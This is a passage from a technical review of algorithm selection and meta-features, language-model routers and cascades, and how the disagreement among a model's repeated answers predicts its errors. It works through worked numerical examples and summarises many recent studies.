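"Meta-learning" can also mean learning to learn, a broader idea that Pereira, dos Santos and Carvalho (2021) mention in *Evaluating Meta-Feature Selection for the Algorithm Recommendation Problem*. The aim there is a model that picks up new skills quickly, such as a network trained on many small tasks so that it can learn the next one from a few examples. Algorithm selection only recommends an algorithm and does not make it learn faster.

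Rivolli, Garcia and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing classification datasets*, catalogue the meta-features that researchers have used. The main groups are:

- Simple measures, such as the number of examples, columns, classes and missing values.
- Statistical measures of the numerical columns, such as their skewness or the correlation between them.
- Information-theoretic measures, such as the entropy of the class labels, or the mutual information between a column and the labels (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other).
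- Model-based measures. These usually come from a decision tree fitted to the data, whose depth and number of leaves indicate how complicated the boundary between the classes is.
- Landmarkers, which are the scores of quick algorithms on the dataset. A common choice is a decision tree that asks only one question. Engineers can also run a full candidate algorithm on a small sample of the data.

A dataset has one skewness value per column, but the model that recommends an algorithm usually needs the same number of inputs for every dataset. Rivolli and colleagues therefore define a meta-feature as a measure followed by a summary, such as the mean or the maximum. The summary can discard important information. For example, one extremely skewed column among 500 hardly changes the mean, but it may cause an algorithm to fail.

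Landmarkers are most like the behavioural signals used in failure prediction, because they record how well an algorithm did on the new data. They take more computation than counting rows, and their values vary from run to run because they depend on random samples.

### Three datasets and two algorithms

Suppose engineers have three past datasets and want to choose between logistic regression, which is a linear model, and a random forest. They record two meta-features, class entropy and a landmarker. Class entropy is 1 bit if the examples are split evenly between two classes and lower otherwise. The landmarker is the accuracy of a quick linear classifier minus that of a classifier that copies the label of the most similar example.

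| Dataset | Class entropy | Landmarker | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.88 | +0.06 | 84% | 81% |
| Plants | 1.00 | −0.12 | 72% | 90% |
| Emails | 0.47 | +0.02 | 95% | 94% |

Always using the random forest would give an average accuracy of 88.3%, and choosing the better algorithm for each dataset would give 89.7%. Suppose a fourth dataset has a class entropy of 0.98 and a landmarker of +0.05. Two rules fit all three past datasets. One is to use the random forest when class entropy is above 0.94, and the other is to use it when the landmarker is negative. For the new dataset, the entropy rule gives the random forest and the landmarker rule gives logistic regression. An engineer might trust the landmarker more because it compares algorithms that resemble the candidates, but both rules fit the table equally well.

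More datasets would help separate the rules, but each extra row requires a new dataset and a run of every candidate on it. Zhu and Ler (2026), in *LLM-Driven Performance-Space Augmentation for Meta-learning-Based Algorithm Selection*, note that one earlier study of regression had only 39 real datasets to learn from, and that much of the field's evidence came from about 100. They added 730 synthetic datasets to 42 real ones. A language model wrote programs to generate the data and revised the programs until linear regression and nearest-neighbour regression reached specified scores.

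Using the synthetic data doubled the share of real test datasets for which the system identified exactly the right set of suitable algorithms. Spreading the synthetic datasets evenly over the possible scores worked better than concentrating them where the two algorithms were about equally good. The task was narrow, however, because four of the five candidate algorithms were versions of linear regression. The system mostly had to choose between a linear model and nearest neighbours, and the synthetic datasets varied in how well those two performed relative to each other.

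Adding meta-features doesn't make up for a lack of datasets. Pereira and colleagues examined 28 collections of algorithm-selection records, most of them about optimisation problems such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Discarding about 80% of the meta-features left accuracy almost unchanged. One collection had 157 features for only 105 problems, so some features will correlate with which algorithm is best by chance. Cunha and colleagues also found no improvement when they pooled the best features from several families to choose among recommendation algorithms.

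### Routers make the choice for every query

A router chooses which language model should answer a query. In Rice's terms, the problems are queries, the algorithms are models, and the performance is correctness, sometimes with a deduction for cost. The same approach can also choose among prompts for one model or decide how much computation to use on each of an agent's tasks.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, describe most routers as a predictor followed by a selector. The predictor estimates the probability $\hat{p}_{i,m}$ that model $m$ will answer query $i$ correctly. If cost matters, the selector chooses the model with the highest value of

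$$U = (1-\lambda)\,\hat{p}_{i,m} - \lambda\,\tilde{c}_{i,m}$$

where $\tilde{c}_{i,m}$ is the model's cost as a fraction of the most expensive candidate's, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of cost, from 0 (ignore it) to 1 (consider nothing else).

Suppose a large model costs 1, a small one costs 0.1, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. On an easy query, the large model has a 90% chance of success and the small one 80%. The large model scores 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 1, or 0.52, and the small one scores 0.62, so the router picks the small model. On a harder query, with chances of 70% and 20%, the scores are 0.36 and 0.14, so the router picks the large model. At these prices, the large model is worth using only if it is at least 22.5 percentage points more likely to be right. On an even harder query, with chances of 20% and 10%, the router should pick the small model because the gap is only 10 points.

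Routers have far more training examples than classical meta-learners, because every query is an example. The public benchmark RouterBench alone has about 22,000 training queries. But each label shows whether a model answered one query correctly, which is much noisier than an accuracy averaged over a dataset. Most routers also have no equivalent of a landmarker, since they choose before any model has attempted the query.

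Researchers measure how much a router could improve by comparing it with an oracle router, a hypothetical router that always picks a model that will answer correctly if there is one. The oracle's accuracy is the share of queries that at least one model gets right. No real router can have advance information about which models will be right, and the oracle's accuracy also includes lucky guesses. If nine models guess independently on a question with four options, at least one of them is right 92.5% of the time, but no real router could do better than 25%.

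### The routing plateau

Lu and colleagues tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, with up to six encoders (networks that turn a query into a list of numbers). The average scores of the top five methods were within about 0.2 points of each other, and the differences were not statistically significant. Even the best combinations of method and encoder scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle.

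Nearest-neighbour lookup, one of the simplest methods, came first, second or third on every benchmark. It finds the training queries most similar to the new one, counts how many of them each model answered correctly, and chooses the model with the highest count.

The results also suggest that some routers send nearly every query to the same model. On RouterBench, one method scored exactly 80.27% with four of its six encoders, as would happen if it always chose the same model. The leading method averaged 80.39%, so if 80.27% is the accuracy of the best single model, routing gained about a tenth of a point. On EmbedLLM, a benchmark with 112 models, the gain over the best single model was around 7 points.

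Better training closes little of the gap to the oracle. Lu and colleagues built a benchmark with nine models and two training sets, one of about 23,000 queries and one of about 302,000. They retrained eight routers on the larger set, using a larger encoder that they fine-tuned for routing. Accuracy rose by 1.24 points on average, almost all of it from combining more data with fine-tuning, and the routers were still 13.3 points below the oracle. Nearest-neighbour lookup with the larger dataset and encoder, but no fine-tuning, matched the retrained routers' average accuracy.

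Luck in single answers does not explain much of it either. On the smaller version of the benchmark, Lu and colleagues drew ten answers from each model for every test query and counted a model as correct if the majority were right. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. In the example of nine guessing models, requiring more than half of ten answers to be right would have reduced the oracle's accuracy from 92.5% to about 16%.

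Repeated sampling can't remove scoring errors that recur in every sample, though. About two thirds of the test queries were reading comprehension or other question answering, where scoring often depends on an exact match or on shared words with a reference answer. A model that usually gives longer answers could lose points in all ten samples without making any error a user would notice. The best router was 15.6 points below the oracle on these queries, compared with 6.5 points on the 128 mathematics queries, where scorers checked whether the answers were equivalent. Part of the oracle gap may therefore come from the scoring.

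### Average strength or knowledge of the query?

Lu and colleagues argue that routers mostly learn how strong each model is on average, and learn little about which model will succeed on a particular query. They looked at hard queries, which for the nine-model pool were those that at most three models answered correctly. Correct answers to these queries were spread fairly evenly over the pool, but the routers chose the models that were strongest overall about as often as they did on other queries. Across the five benchmarks, hard queries made up 9% to 43% of the total and accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap to the oracle. In the nine-model pool, nearest-neighbour lookup chose a model that answered correctly on 34% of hard queries, while a random choice would do so at most a third of the time.

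A router can be right to prefer the strongest model. If one model is right 70% of the time and another 60%, and the query's wording raises the weaker model's chance by only 5 points, the stronger model is still the better choice. A router that uses some information about individual queries could therefore make the same choices as one that uses none. But the hard queries show that whatever query-level information these routers have is rarely strong enough to change the choice correctly.

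Comparisons between routers support the same conclusion. Some pairs of routers chose different models on as many as 70% of queries, yet the typical difference in accuracy between two routers was only 0.3 to 0.6 points. In most of these disagreements, both chosen models were right or both were wrong. In the rest, each router's choice was right about as often as the other's.

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested routers on a pool of 20 small models and a pool of 13 flagship models. With the small models, the leading methods again had similar accuracy, and came close to a rule that sends every question in a dataset to the model with the best record on that dataset. This suggests a slightly more generous explanation, that routers can distinguish subjects such as mathematics and programming and choose the better model for each. Replacing the encoder with much weaker ones made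 no significant difference, as one would expect if the router only needs to recognise the subject.

Even so, when at most three of the 20 small models could answer a query, the two routers that Li and colleagues examined usually chose a model that couldn't. They were right about 24% of the time, compared with at most 15% for a random choice.

Rough predictions of which model will succeed can still save money. The best router in the flagship pool was up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the strongest single model in the pool, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several other routers failed to match GPT-5. The commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate, but it chose from its own list of models, so the gap may partly reflect the models available to it rather than its choices. Response time also matters, since two models with similar accuracy and prices took an estimated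 32 and 262 seconds to respond on one benchmark.

### Reading a model's activity before it answers

Lu and colleagues suggest that routers need evidence beyond the query, such as part of a model's attempt at an answer. Some of that evidence may be available during prefill, when a language model processes the prompt before producing its first token. In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) ran each query through one or more open-weight models, whose internal activity anyone can read, and stopped each model before it answered. They took the activity at the last prompt token from a selected layer, compressed it, and trained a small network to predict which candidate models would answer correctly. The candidates could include closed models, because all that training needed from them was a record of their right and wrong answers.

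They compared this router with several that used only the text of the query. The table gives accuracy when cost is ignored.

| Pool | Best single model | Best text-only router | Activation router | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier (11 candidates) | 65.4% | 73.7% | 76.3% | 89.3% |
| Small (20) | 71.2% | 74.0% | 75.4% | 92.0% |
| Mixed (9) | 82.2% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 89.4% |

The activation router closed less than half of the gap between the best single model and the oracle in every pool: 45.6% in the frontier pool, 20.4% in the small pool and 17.3% in the mixed pool. Much of that improvement was available from the text alone. Reading activations added 2.6 points in the frontier pool, 1.4 in the small pool and 0.1 in the mixed pool.

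It also appears to carry more information about the question than about the state of the model that will answer it. In the frontier pool, activity from the open model Qwen3.5-122B gave the best predictions for every candidate, and for several open models across the study, another model's activity predicted their correctness better than their own did. The router can therefore work without access to a candidate's own activity, by combining another model's activity on the prompt with a record of which kinds of prompt each candidate gets wrong. Rabiee and Biswas's failure predictor worked in a similar way when they retrained it on the errors of a second stereo algorithm. Comparing predictions from a model's own activity with those from another model's is not a clean test of self-knowledge, because a larger model may understand a question better than the smaller model whose answer it is predicting.

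Another model's activity is more useful than an ordinary encoding of the text, possibly because a model preparing to answer a problem also represents features that make it hard. Many encoders learn to give similar codes to texts with similar meanings, so two algebra problems can have similar codes even if one is much harder. The difference is probably not due to size alone, since Li and colleagues saw little change when they replaced a 7-billion-parameter encoder with one of 23 million parameters.

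The predictions were weaker on unfamiliar material. The activation router's average AUROC was 0.88 on the mixed pool, which combines standard exam questions, programming tasks and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. A predictor can do well on this pool partly by recognising which test a question comes from. When Varshney and colleagues removed Humanity's Last Exam from the training data and tested only on its questions, the activation router's AUROC was 0.64, and the text-only routers reached 0.55 at most. Accuracy was 11.4 points lower than with a router trained on such questions. The loss was only 0.7 points when a router trained on science and engineering questions was tested on humanities and social science questions from the same test.

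### Trying the cheap model first

A cascade sends the query to a cheap model, checks the answer, and passes the query to a stronger model only if the answer fails the check. The check predicts failure from an actual attempt, and the savings depend on how well it does so.

Suppose the cheap model costs 1 per query and is right 70% of the time, while the strong model costs 10 and is right 85% of the time. The check accepts 90% of the cheap model's correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 queries, the cascade keeps 63 correct answers and 9 wrong ones, and sends the other 28 queries to the strong model. These are harder than average, so suppose the strong model gets 60% right, or about 17. The cascade then answers 80 queries correctly at an average cost of 3.8 per query. That is much cheaper than always using the strong model, but 5 points less accurate.

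If the check accepted only 10% of the wrong answers, the cascade would keep 3 errors and pass 34 queries to the strong model. If the strong model again answered 60% of those correctly, the cascade would get about 83 right at a cost of 4.4. Rejecting more answers brings accuracy closer to the strong model's but reduces the savings. If the check rejected more than 90% of all answers, the cascade would cost more than using the strong model for everything.

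In *LLMRouterBench*, Li and colleagues report that FrugalGPT, an early cascade for language models, struggled to save money while matching the accuracy of the best single model. Varshney and colleagues object more generally that cascades add the cost of extra attempts without improving the initial choice of model. They are right about the cost, but a first attempt can reveal things that the query doesn't, such as a program that fails its tests or a calculation that contradicts itself.

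One weak result for one cascade doesn't show whether such evidence could close more of the oracle gap. The result depends heavily on what the check measures. If a check rejects answers mainly because the question looks difficult, it adds little to what a router could have predicted from the query, and the cascade has already run a model to produce the answer.

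## Diversity of repeated answers as a sign of error

A cascade can check a cheap model's answer by asking it the same question again. Language models normally pick each token at random from weighted candidates, so repeated runs can end in different answers. If ten runs produce six different answers to an arithmetic problem, at least five of those answers are wrong. All ten runs can also agree on a wrong answer.

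Self-consistency uses such samples to raise accuracy. It draws several reasoning paths, ignores how each one reached its conclusion, and returns the most common final answer. In effect, it estimates how likely the model is to end at an answer $a$ from that answer's share of the $m$ samples:

$$P(a) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

The term inside the sum is 1 if sample $i$ gave the answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. The estimate doesn't require token probabilities, which are unavailable for most commercial models. A majority vote keeps only the most common answer. Ngu and colleagues kept the whole distribution of answers and tested whether its spread predicts that the most common answer is wrong.

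### Three measures of spread

The first two measures treat each answer as a set of elements, such as the numbers that solve a word problem. If $P(e)$ is the share of answers that contain element $e$, the entropy $H$ and the Gini impurity $G$ are:

$$H = -\sum_{e} P(e)\log P(e) \qquad\qquad G = 1-\sum_{e} P(e)^2$$

Suppose a system answers a numerical question ten times, giving one number seven times, another twice and a third once. The entropy of these answers, using natural logarithms, is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303, or 0.80. The Gini impurity is the chance that two answers drawn at random (with replacement) differ, which here is 1 − (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), or 0.46. Both measures are zero when all ten answers are identical, whether the answers are right or wrong.

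The definitions give odd results when an answer has more than one element. A poster by Ngu, *Diversity Measures for Error Prediction in Large Language Models*, shows one such question from the experiments, in which one whole number is three times another and adding 20 to the smaller gives 6 more than the larger. The solution is 7 and 21. If all ten samples return that pair, $P(7)$ and $P(21)$ are both 1, so the Gini impurity is 1 − (1 + 1), or −1.

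| Ten answers | Entropy | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|
| Ten of {12} | 0 | 0 |
| Five of {12}, five of {15} | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Ten of {7, 21} | 0 | −1 |
| Five of {7, 21}, five of {7, 14} | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| Five of {7, 21}, five of {8, 24} | 1.39 | 0 |

In the last row the samples disagree about both numbers, yet the Gini impurity is the same as for ten identical one-number answers. Entropy is zero for any unanimous batch, but it is twice as high for an even split between two pairs as for an even split between two single numbers. So neither score can be compared across answers of different sizes. In a dataset that mixes sizes, the Gini impurity also depends partly on the number of unknowns in the question, which reflects the task rather than the model's uncertainty. Treating each whole answer as one element would solve this, but it would ignore partial agreement such as the shared 7 in the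 fourth row.

The third measure uses embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. It averages the distance from each answer's embedding $v_i$ to their centroid $c$, which is the mean of all the embeddings:

$$D = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d(v_i, c)$$

The average distance of the answers' embeddings from their centroid works for free text, and it can cover the reasoning as well as the final answer. Unlike entropy, it depends on how far apart the answers are. If the three answers in the 7–2–1 example lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the centroid is 0.4 and the average distance is 0.56. If they lie at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the average distance is only 0.056, although the samples disagree just as often. Ngu and colleagues suspect that the embeddings of numerical answers lie close together even when the answers disagree, because a missing minus sign changes the meaning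 completely but may hardly move the embedding.

### The GPT-3.5 experiments

Ngu and colleagues tested the measures on GPT-3.5 with three datasets and collected 20 responses to each question. CSQA has multiple-choice commonsense questions, DRAW-1K has algebra word problems, and the last-letter task requires joining the final letters of several words. They repeated the tests at five temperatures from 0.3 to 0.9.

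To relate entropy to failure, they calculated the share of questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong among those with entropy above a cut-off, and repeated this for different cut-offs. They did the same for questions below a cut-off. Every group contained at least 100 questions. At a temperature of 0.7, a straight line fitted the resulting points well, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance that the line explains) of about 0.80 on CSQA, 0.97 on DRAW-1K and 0.88 to 0.98 on the last-letter task. Gini impurity gave similar results.

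Distance to the centroid was less consistently related to failure. When fewer than half of the answers were wrong, failures became more common as the distance grew. When failure was common, the trend sometimes reversed, and groups with more scattered responses failed less often. This happened on the last-letter task at the two lowest temperatures, and on CSQA at every temperature once the failure rate had passed its peak.

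Ngu and colleagues suggest that when a model usually fails, varied answers give it more chances to be right by luck. That is plausible for multiple-choice questions, but on the last-letter task a random string of letters is almost never right. GPT-3.5 may have kept making the same mistake on that task at low temperatures, so that its answers varied on questions where it sometimes avoided the mistake. Under either explanation, a user needs a rough idea of the model's accuracy before treating disagreement among its answers as a sign of error.

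### From groups of questions to single ones

The high $R^2$ values describe groups of at least 100 questions, and neighbouring groups share most of their questions. Averaging over a group removes nearly all the noise that makes single questions hard to predict. Suppose the chance of failure rises evenly from 30% for the least varied answers to 50% for the most varied. With enough data, the failure rates of the cumulative groups would fit a straight line with an $R^2$ close to 1. But for single questions, diversity would explain only 1.4% of the variance in outcomes, and its AUROC would be 0.57.

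The study's trained classifiers are better evidence of how well the measures work on single questions. Ngu and colleagues followed the approach of Daftry and colleagues and trained a second model on recorded failures, with the three diversity measures as inputs. They balanced the training data so that half the cases were failures, but left the test data unbalanced.

The failure rate of each test set follows from the published results. If $f$ is the failure rate, $r_f$ the share of failures that the classifier recognises and $r_s$ the share of successes that it recognises, then

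$$\text{accuracy} = f\,r_f + (1-f)\,r_s \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = \frac{r_s - \text{accuracy}}{r_s - r_f}$$

For the most accurate DRAW-1K classifier, $f$ is (0.857 − 0.769) / (0.857 − 0.381), or 18.5%. The other four classifiers give values between 18% and 19%. Always predicting success would therefore be 81% to 82% accurate, which is more accurate than every trained classifier.

| Dataset | Failure rate | Accuracy of always predicting success | Best classifier's accuracy | Best balanced accuracy |
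|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 39% | 61% | 67% | 63% |
| DRAW-1K | 18–19% | 81–82% | 77% | 73% |
| Last letter | 43% | 57% | 68% | 68% |

The best classifier on DRAW-1K had higher balanced accuracy, a measure that is 50% for any constant prediction, than those on the other two datasets. In 100 questions with 18 or 19 failures, one of the neural networks would flag about 31 questions and catch about 13 of the failures. Its flags were right 41% of the time, more than double the base rate of failure. A stricter threshold raised that to over 70% but caught fewer than a fifth of the failures. Very scattered answers were therefore a fairly reliable sign of failure, but most failures occurred without them.

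Removing either entropy or Gini impurity from the inputs made little difference, because the two carry nearly the same information. Removing both lowered performance, most on DRAW-1K, where distance to the centroid was a poor substitute for them.

### Choosing a prompt by agreement

Diversity can also help choose among prompts. For each dataset, Ngu and colleagues wrote 20 prompts, each containing 30 randomly chosen questions with their answers, and tested GPT-3.5 on 100 questions with every prompt. For each question, they used the majority answer from the prompt that produced the least diverse responses.

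Choosing the prompt whose responses had the lowest entropy led to 14% fewer failures than the average prompt on CSQA, a difference of 4 percentage points, and 45% fewer on DRAW-1K, a difference of 17 points. This method did better than 19 of the 20 prompts on both datasets. On the last-letter task, where every prompt failed more than half the time, it did 1.6% worse than the average prompt and better than only six of the prompts. When most answers are wrong, the prompt with the most consistent responses may be the one that most reliably triggers the same error.

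Selection by distance to the centroid did worse. On DRAW-1K it failed 18% more often than the average prompt, probably because different numbers have similar embeddings.

The full method uses 400 responses per question, although five prompts were enough to beat the average on CSQA and two were enough on DRAW-1K. Ngu and colleagues compared it with single prompts, each with 20 responses, but not with a majority vote over all 400. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra samples and the variety of prompts rather than from choosing the most consistent prompt.

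They also combined the method with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples include worked reasoning. On DRAW-1K, each technique alone brought the failure rate down to 31%. Using both, with only three prompts, cut that rate by more than 30%, to below about 22%. The improvement might have been small, since step-by-step reasoning already makes answers less varied.

### Agreement in newer models

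GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and newer models make fewer errors on such questions, so researchers have moved to harder ones. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers from three sizes of GPT-4.1, with 50 samples per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

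The correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer was positive in all 12 comparisons but ranged from only 0.20 to 0.59. These are Spearman correlations, which depend on ranks. If few questions have tied scores, such a correlation $\rho$ can be converted to an AUROC as follows, where $p$ is the share of majority answers that are correct:

$$\text{AUROC} \approx 0.5 + \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{12\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

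Ding's range then corresponds to AUROCs of roughly 0.62 to 0.87. The lowest values came from GPQA and the highest from AIME, and the answer format explains part of this difference. A model that doesn't know the answer to a four-option question will still guess correctly a quarter of the time, and nothing in its behaviour distinguishes those correct guesses from the wrong ones.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, calculated the limit this sets. Suppose a model knows a share $K$ of the answers and guesses evenly among the options on the rest, so that each guess has a chance $c$ of being right. Its accuracy is $a = K + (1-K)c$. A perfect signal would rank every known answer above every error, but it could rank a lucky guess above an error only half the time, so

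$$\text{highest possible AUROC} = \frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

Gemma-3-12B was 38.6% accurate on GPQA Diamond, which implies that it could answer 18% of the questions without guessing and that 53% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. This limits the score for agreement to 0.735. The actual score was 0.605, which is still weak but much closer to the limit than to a perfect 1. Lucky guesses probably also lowered Ngu and colleagues' results on CSQA, which is also multiple choice.

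The largest model in Ding's study had the least useful agreement, which guessing does not explain. On the same GPQA questions, GPT-4.1's repeated answers agreed more than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini (89% against 82% on average), but its majority answers were slightly less accurate (48% against 52%). On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The data came from coursework in which students wrote their own prompts and did not record model versions. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and a single prompt, and again found higher agreement without higher accuracy.

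### Are wrong reasoning traces more varied?

Agreement depends only on final answers, but the reasoning before them may also vary more when a model is wrong. In *Know Thy Reasoner*, Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) analysed 260,040 reasoning traces on about 1,000 very difficult mathematics problems, usually 32 per problem for each model. The models came from the Qwen, OLMo and Nemotron families. Each family included a base model, trained only to continue text, and at least one post-trained model, trained further to follow instructions or solve problems.

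They measured spread as the root-mean-square distance of the traces from their centroid, which is close to the third measure of Ngu and colleagues. In the Nemotron base model, the spread was 0.41 for correct traces and 0.57 for incorrect ones. The gap was smaller in the other base models, at 0.30 against 0.36 for Qwen and 0.36 against 0.40 for OLMo. In the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and OLMo, the gap almost disappeared. The Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different responses a set contains, showed the same overall pattern.

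Part of the gap in base models may reflect the difficulty of the problems. Choraria and colleagues measured the spread of correct and incorrect traces separately for each problem, then averaged each measure over the problems with at least two traces of that kind. The average for incorrect traces therefore includes problems the model never solved and leaves out those it always solved. If hard problems produce more varied reasoning in general, incorrect traces would look more varied even if correct and incorrect traces for the same problem were equally spread out. Comparing them only on problems with several traces of both kinds would separate the effect of difficulty from that of correctness.

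*TRACES* (2026), a study of when to stop a model's reasoning early, looked at variety within a single reasoning trace rather than across repeated answers. It labelled each step by type and found that incorrect traces had a more varied mix of steps and more loops. A predictor based on this variety would need only one run, but variety may also increase because harder problems need more kinds of step.

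### How post-training changes the spread

The gap nearly disappears in instruction-tuned models, which matters because most people use post-trained models. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the Olmo 3 models through each stage of training. They drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average distance between the responses' embeddings.

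The reasoning version of the model lost 62% of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning, where it learned to imitate reasoning traces from two other models. Training on pairs of better and worse responses and then reinforcement learning changed little, and the finished model kept 38%. The version that answers directly learned from a wider range of sources. It lost 38% in supervised fine-tuning and another 23% in training on the paired responses, and ended with 34%. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% on average but were much less accurate on several tasks.

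Lower diversity makes a failure signal worse when wrong answers become more alike, but two other causes of lower diversity need not. If training removes mainly wrong answers, the samples agree more because the model is right more often. If training makes correct answers more alike, any remaining disagreement may even be a clearer warning. Karouzos and colleagues separated these two effects by measuring diversity among correct responses only. Narrowing among correct responses accounted for 57% to 64% of the lost diversity in mathematics, but less than 10% on HumanEval, a programming benchmark.

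Althoubi tested Qwen3 models, which can run with or without a written reasoning phase on the same weights. He sampled eight answers per problem and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. For example, wrong answers of 12, 12 and 15 form three pairs, one of which matches, so the chance is 1/3. This chance was higher with reasoning on in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark. For the 8-billion-parameter model on the MATH-500 benchmark, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51.

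Reasoning also made the model more accurate, so the two settings got different problems wrong. Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems where both settings produced at least two wrong answers. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough such problems, and reasoning increased the chance of a match in all nine.

With reasoning on, the failure signal was somewhat weaker but still useful. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four benchmarks. Across all eight models in the study, entropy over the eight sampled answers had average AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.88. Entropy over the token probabilities within an answer was far less dependable, with an AUROC that ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 across benchmarks for a single model. Ngu and colleagues therefore lose less than it might seem by not using token probabilities.

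Karouzos and colleagues seem to contradict Althoubi on one point. When they switched off the reasoning phase in the Olmo reasoning models, diversity did not recover, so they concluded that training had built the loss of diversity into the weights. But they measured diversity mainly with embeddings, which can hardly distinguish a solution that ends in 12 from one that ends in 15. A separate test for logical contradiction found more conflict between responses to mathematics problems when reasoning was off. The same change may therefore have occurred in both studies, and the embeddings may have failed to detect it for the same reason that they did badly on DRAW-1K.

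*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) gives a reason to expect that the variation remaining after instruction tuning is more informative. Cheng and colleagues drew 100 responses to each of 400 prompts from the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. Instruction tuning often reduced the uncertainty about each token, measured by the effective number of plausible continuations, by 60% to 80%. But that uncertainty was a much better guide to differences in meaning in the tuned models, where the slope relating the two was almost three times as steep after adjusting for response length. Fewer of the differences between tuned models' responses should therefore be mere rewording, although the researchers did not test whether differences in meaning are associated with errors.

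### Temperature and sample count

Users can't undo post-training, but they can often choose the temperature. At temperature $T$, a token with an ordinary probability $p_i$ receives the probability

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two one-token answers. At a temperature of 1, ten samples would all agree less than 1% of the time. At 0.1, the preferred answer's probability rises to 0.98 and all ten would agree about 84% of the time, so the samples would usually hide the model's uncertainty. A high temperature can exaggerate uncertainty instead. If one of two possible answers has a probability of 0.9 at a temperature of 1, that probability drops to 0.68 at a temperature of 3, and the model looks unsure of an answer it strongly favours.

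In experiments with newer models, temperatures around 1 mostly work best. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) studied models that call software functions, using an entropy measure that treats equivalent calls as the same answer. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduced the AUROC by up to 0.09, while raising it to 1.5 added up to 0.04, but still higher temperatures undid the improvement. For questions about images, *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) found the best results between 0.8 and 1. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) found that most sampling-based scores did best near 1, and noted that the answer shown to the user can still come from a separate run at a lower temperature.

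No single temperature is best for every question. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) studied the chance that at least one of several samples is correct, and found that harder questions are less likely to share an efficient temperature. Even so, mixing temperatures gained little over one well-chosen value. This result is about finding a correct answer rather than predicting errors, but it gives little reason to expect much from tuning the temperature for each question.

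More samples make the estimate of spread more precise, with diminishing returns, but past a certain point they do little to improve the prediction of errors. If an answer's true share is 70%, its share in ten samples has a standard error of 14 percentage points, and halving that takes 40 samples. In the function-calling study, going from 10 to 30 samples added 0.01 to 0.03 to the AUROC, and 40 samples did no better than 30. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, most of the improvement came between 5 and about 15 to 20 samples. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026), AUROC hardly changed between 5 and 25 samples, but calibration improved until about 10. Ding's weak correlations came from 50 samples per question, where sampling noise is small.

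Each sample from a reasoning model takes a lot of compute, because it requires another long reasoning trace. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agreement among a few samples predicts errors. The table gives average AUROCs for three reasoning models on 17 tasks.

| Subject | Agreement, 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples | 2 samples plus stated confidence |
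|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Other science and technical subjects | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities and other subjects | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Two answers either match or don't, so agreement between two samples can't rank the many questions on which they match. The last column shows the average of agreement and the model's stated confidence, which breaks some of those ties. This combination did better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. The two signals were least correlated when there were few samples, which is also when combining them helped most.

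*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that disagreement among final answers can show that accepting one is risky, but doesn't identify the reasoning step that caused the samples to diverge. Users also can't determine from it whether two differently worded answers conflict unless someone first decides which answers count as the same.

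## Disagreement in meaning and disagreement between models

Counting repeated answers works well when an answer is a number or an option letter, but free-text answers can differ in wording and still agree in meaning. A model asked three times for the capital of Canada might reply "Ottawa", "It's Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital", which would count as three different answers if exact strings were compared. Semantic entropy groups answers that share a meaning and measures how spread out the answers are across the groups.

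Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 and found that it predicted a model's errors better than entropy over the wordings did. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect hallucinations, and it has since become a standard baseline.

### From five answers to one score

Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, set out the usual procedure:

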